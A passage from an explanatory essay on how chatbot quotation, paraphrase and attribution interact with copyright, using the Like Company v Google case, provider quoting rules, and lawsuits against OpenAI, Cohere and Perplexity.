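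The example in the case shows how far legal risk and faithfulness can diverge. In July 2023, Like Company's site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user asked for a summary of the article, Gemini described a special pool of 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and 1,000 cubic metres of water in it. None of this was in the article, and the figures don't even fit together unless the pool was only about half full, since

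25 × 15 × 5 = 1,875 cubic metres

heise's *AI training with protected works becomes a case for the ECJ* had reported the publisher's accusation as one of a "more or less verbatim summary". Szpunar finds that the example does not appear to meet his test for infringement. A summary that stayed close to the article would have been more faithful, but also more likely to infringe.

In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) take a narrower view of the publishers' right. They argue that summaries fall outside it if they paraphrase content within "very short extracts". This would protect a one-sentence answer better than a summary that follows a whole article point by point.

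Paraphrasing therefore only partly solves the copyright problem. A summary is safest legally when it departs from the article's phrasing and structure, but Dreyer and colleagues found that a model tends to make more mistakes the further it moves from the source.

The conflict is smallest for short answers. If someone asks whether the nurses who napped reported fewer errors, "Yes, they did" is faithful and copies nothing that copyright protects. The conflict is greatest when a user asks for a full account of an article, because a faithful one may leave little reason to read the original.

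### Limits on how much a model may quote

Chatbot providers have a legal reason to limit quotation. In Szpunar's view, they are responsible for infringing answers if such answers are inherent in their business model or if they have not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes the opinion as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles.

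Some providers already had such rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, tells its models to respect creators' intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's 2025 web search instructions for Claude 4 were more specific. Users extracted them, and Willison discussed them on his blog. They allowed only one short quotation from each search result, in quotation marks, and prohibited long summaries that could displace the original. Both companies revise their instructions often, so the current wording may differ.

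A limit on quotation length can prevent a model from quoting enough evidence. Suppose a model may quote at most 20 words from a source, and a nurse asks when she must not nap. The hospital guideline, invented for this example, is 25 words long: "Do not nap if either of these applies: You are the only nurse on the ward. One of your patients needs checks every 15 minutes." The quote breaks off after "One of your patients", so the nurse doesn't learn the second condition. The model could paraphrase that condition, but then she would have no exact text to check the paraphrase against.

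In the study of real guidelines by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, models also used longer quotes when they had to support every point of a claim. A rule against quoting more than a few words would push models back towards quotes that support only part of a claim.

A fixed limit also treats all sources alike. Such a limit makes more sense for a newspaper article found on the web than for a hospital's own guideline, where the hospital owns the text and leaving out a condition could harm a patient. Developers could set the limit by source instead. Anthropic's Citations feature already differs from the search instructions, since it returns whole sentences from documents that a developer or user supplies.

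### Copying without quotation marks

Systems that encourage copying, such as CopyPasteLLM, can produce answers made largely of source text without marking any of it as quotation. A reader may assume that the model wrote these sentences, and if the reader pastes them into a report, people who read the report may assume the same.

Plagiarism is passing off someone else's words as one's own, whereas copyright infringement is copying protected work without permission or a legal exception. Someone can plagiarise a book that is out of copyright, or infringe the copyright in a newer one while crediting its author. If a copied sentence isn't marked as a quotation, a citation after it credits the source for the information but doesn't show that the wording is borrowed too.

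A program can add the missing quotation marks after the model has finished. It has the source passages, so it can find long runs of matching words and mark them. The developer has to choose a minimum length for these runs. If the minimum is too short, common phrases count as quotations, as they do in the QUIP score. Borrowed phrases stay unmarked if it is too long. The program also can't detect a sentence that copies the structure of a source sentence but changes most of the words.

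In the United States, removing an author's name or a copyright notice can be a separate offence from copying. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) reports that a judge let a publisher proceed with a claim that such information was intentionally removed. A developer who splits articles into chunks should therefore store the author, title and publisher with every chunk. The system also needs these details to credit its quotes.

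An answer can also credit a publisher with text it did not write. According to the complaint against Cohere, when retrieval was off and a user asked for a particular article, Command often generated a fake one under the publisher's name. The judge allowed the publishers' trademark claims over these fake articles to proceed. Extractive grounding reduces this legal risk because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the publisher's article.

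Accurate attribution can hurt the provider, however. In Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, one lawyer said Perplexity had probably "shot itself in the foot" with its citations, since they made it easy for publishers to trace where its information came from. But omitting citations would prevent readers from checking the answers and weaken any defence under the EU's quotation exception.

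### Short quotations, licences and links

When a system has no licence, the most useful remedy is to put a short, marked quotation beside a conclusion in the model's own words. In the earlier question about two film directors, the answer needed only five words from each source to show that one was Argentine and the other British. A reader can check those words, and nobody would read them in place of the original articles. But short quotes cannot prove every claim, as the napping rule shows. They also don't settle whether the system was allowed to copy the whole article to retrieve it. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft also dispute that copying.

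A licence can cover the copying and permit longer quotations. Licensing suits systems that need complete passages, such as a search tool for medical or legal publications. But a system that can only quote licensed publishers may have to skip a better source whose publisher has not signed an agreement. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), experts expect chatbot companies to move towards licences because they need fresh news.

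Others doubt that licensing will help publishers much. Szpunar's opinion assumes that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that no competition authority has found this. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could lead to a "licensing economy" dominated by non-European multinationals, without resolving whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue.

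Links are the easiest remedy to add and carry the least legal risk, but they achieve the least on their own. A reader has to search the linked page for the evidence, which takes longer than checking a quote. A link also doesn't make up for an answer that replaces the article, because a reader who already has the article's content has little reason to click. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft say that AI companies crawl their sites 1,500 times for every visitor they send back.

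How much to quote depends mostly on the source. A hospital can quote its own guideline in full, including the conditions. A developer who has no licence for a news article would do better to have the model answer briefly in its own words, support the answer with a short marked quote, and link to the article.
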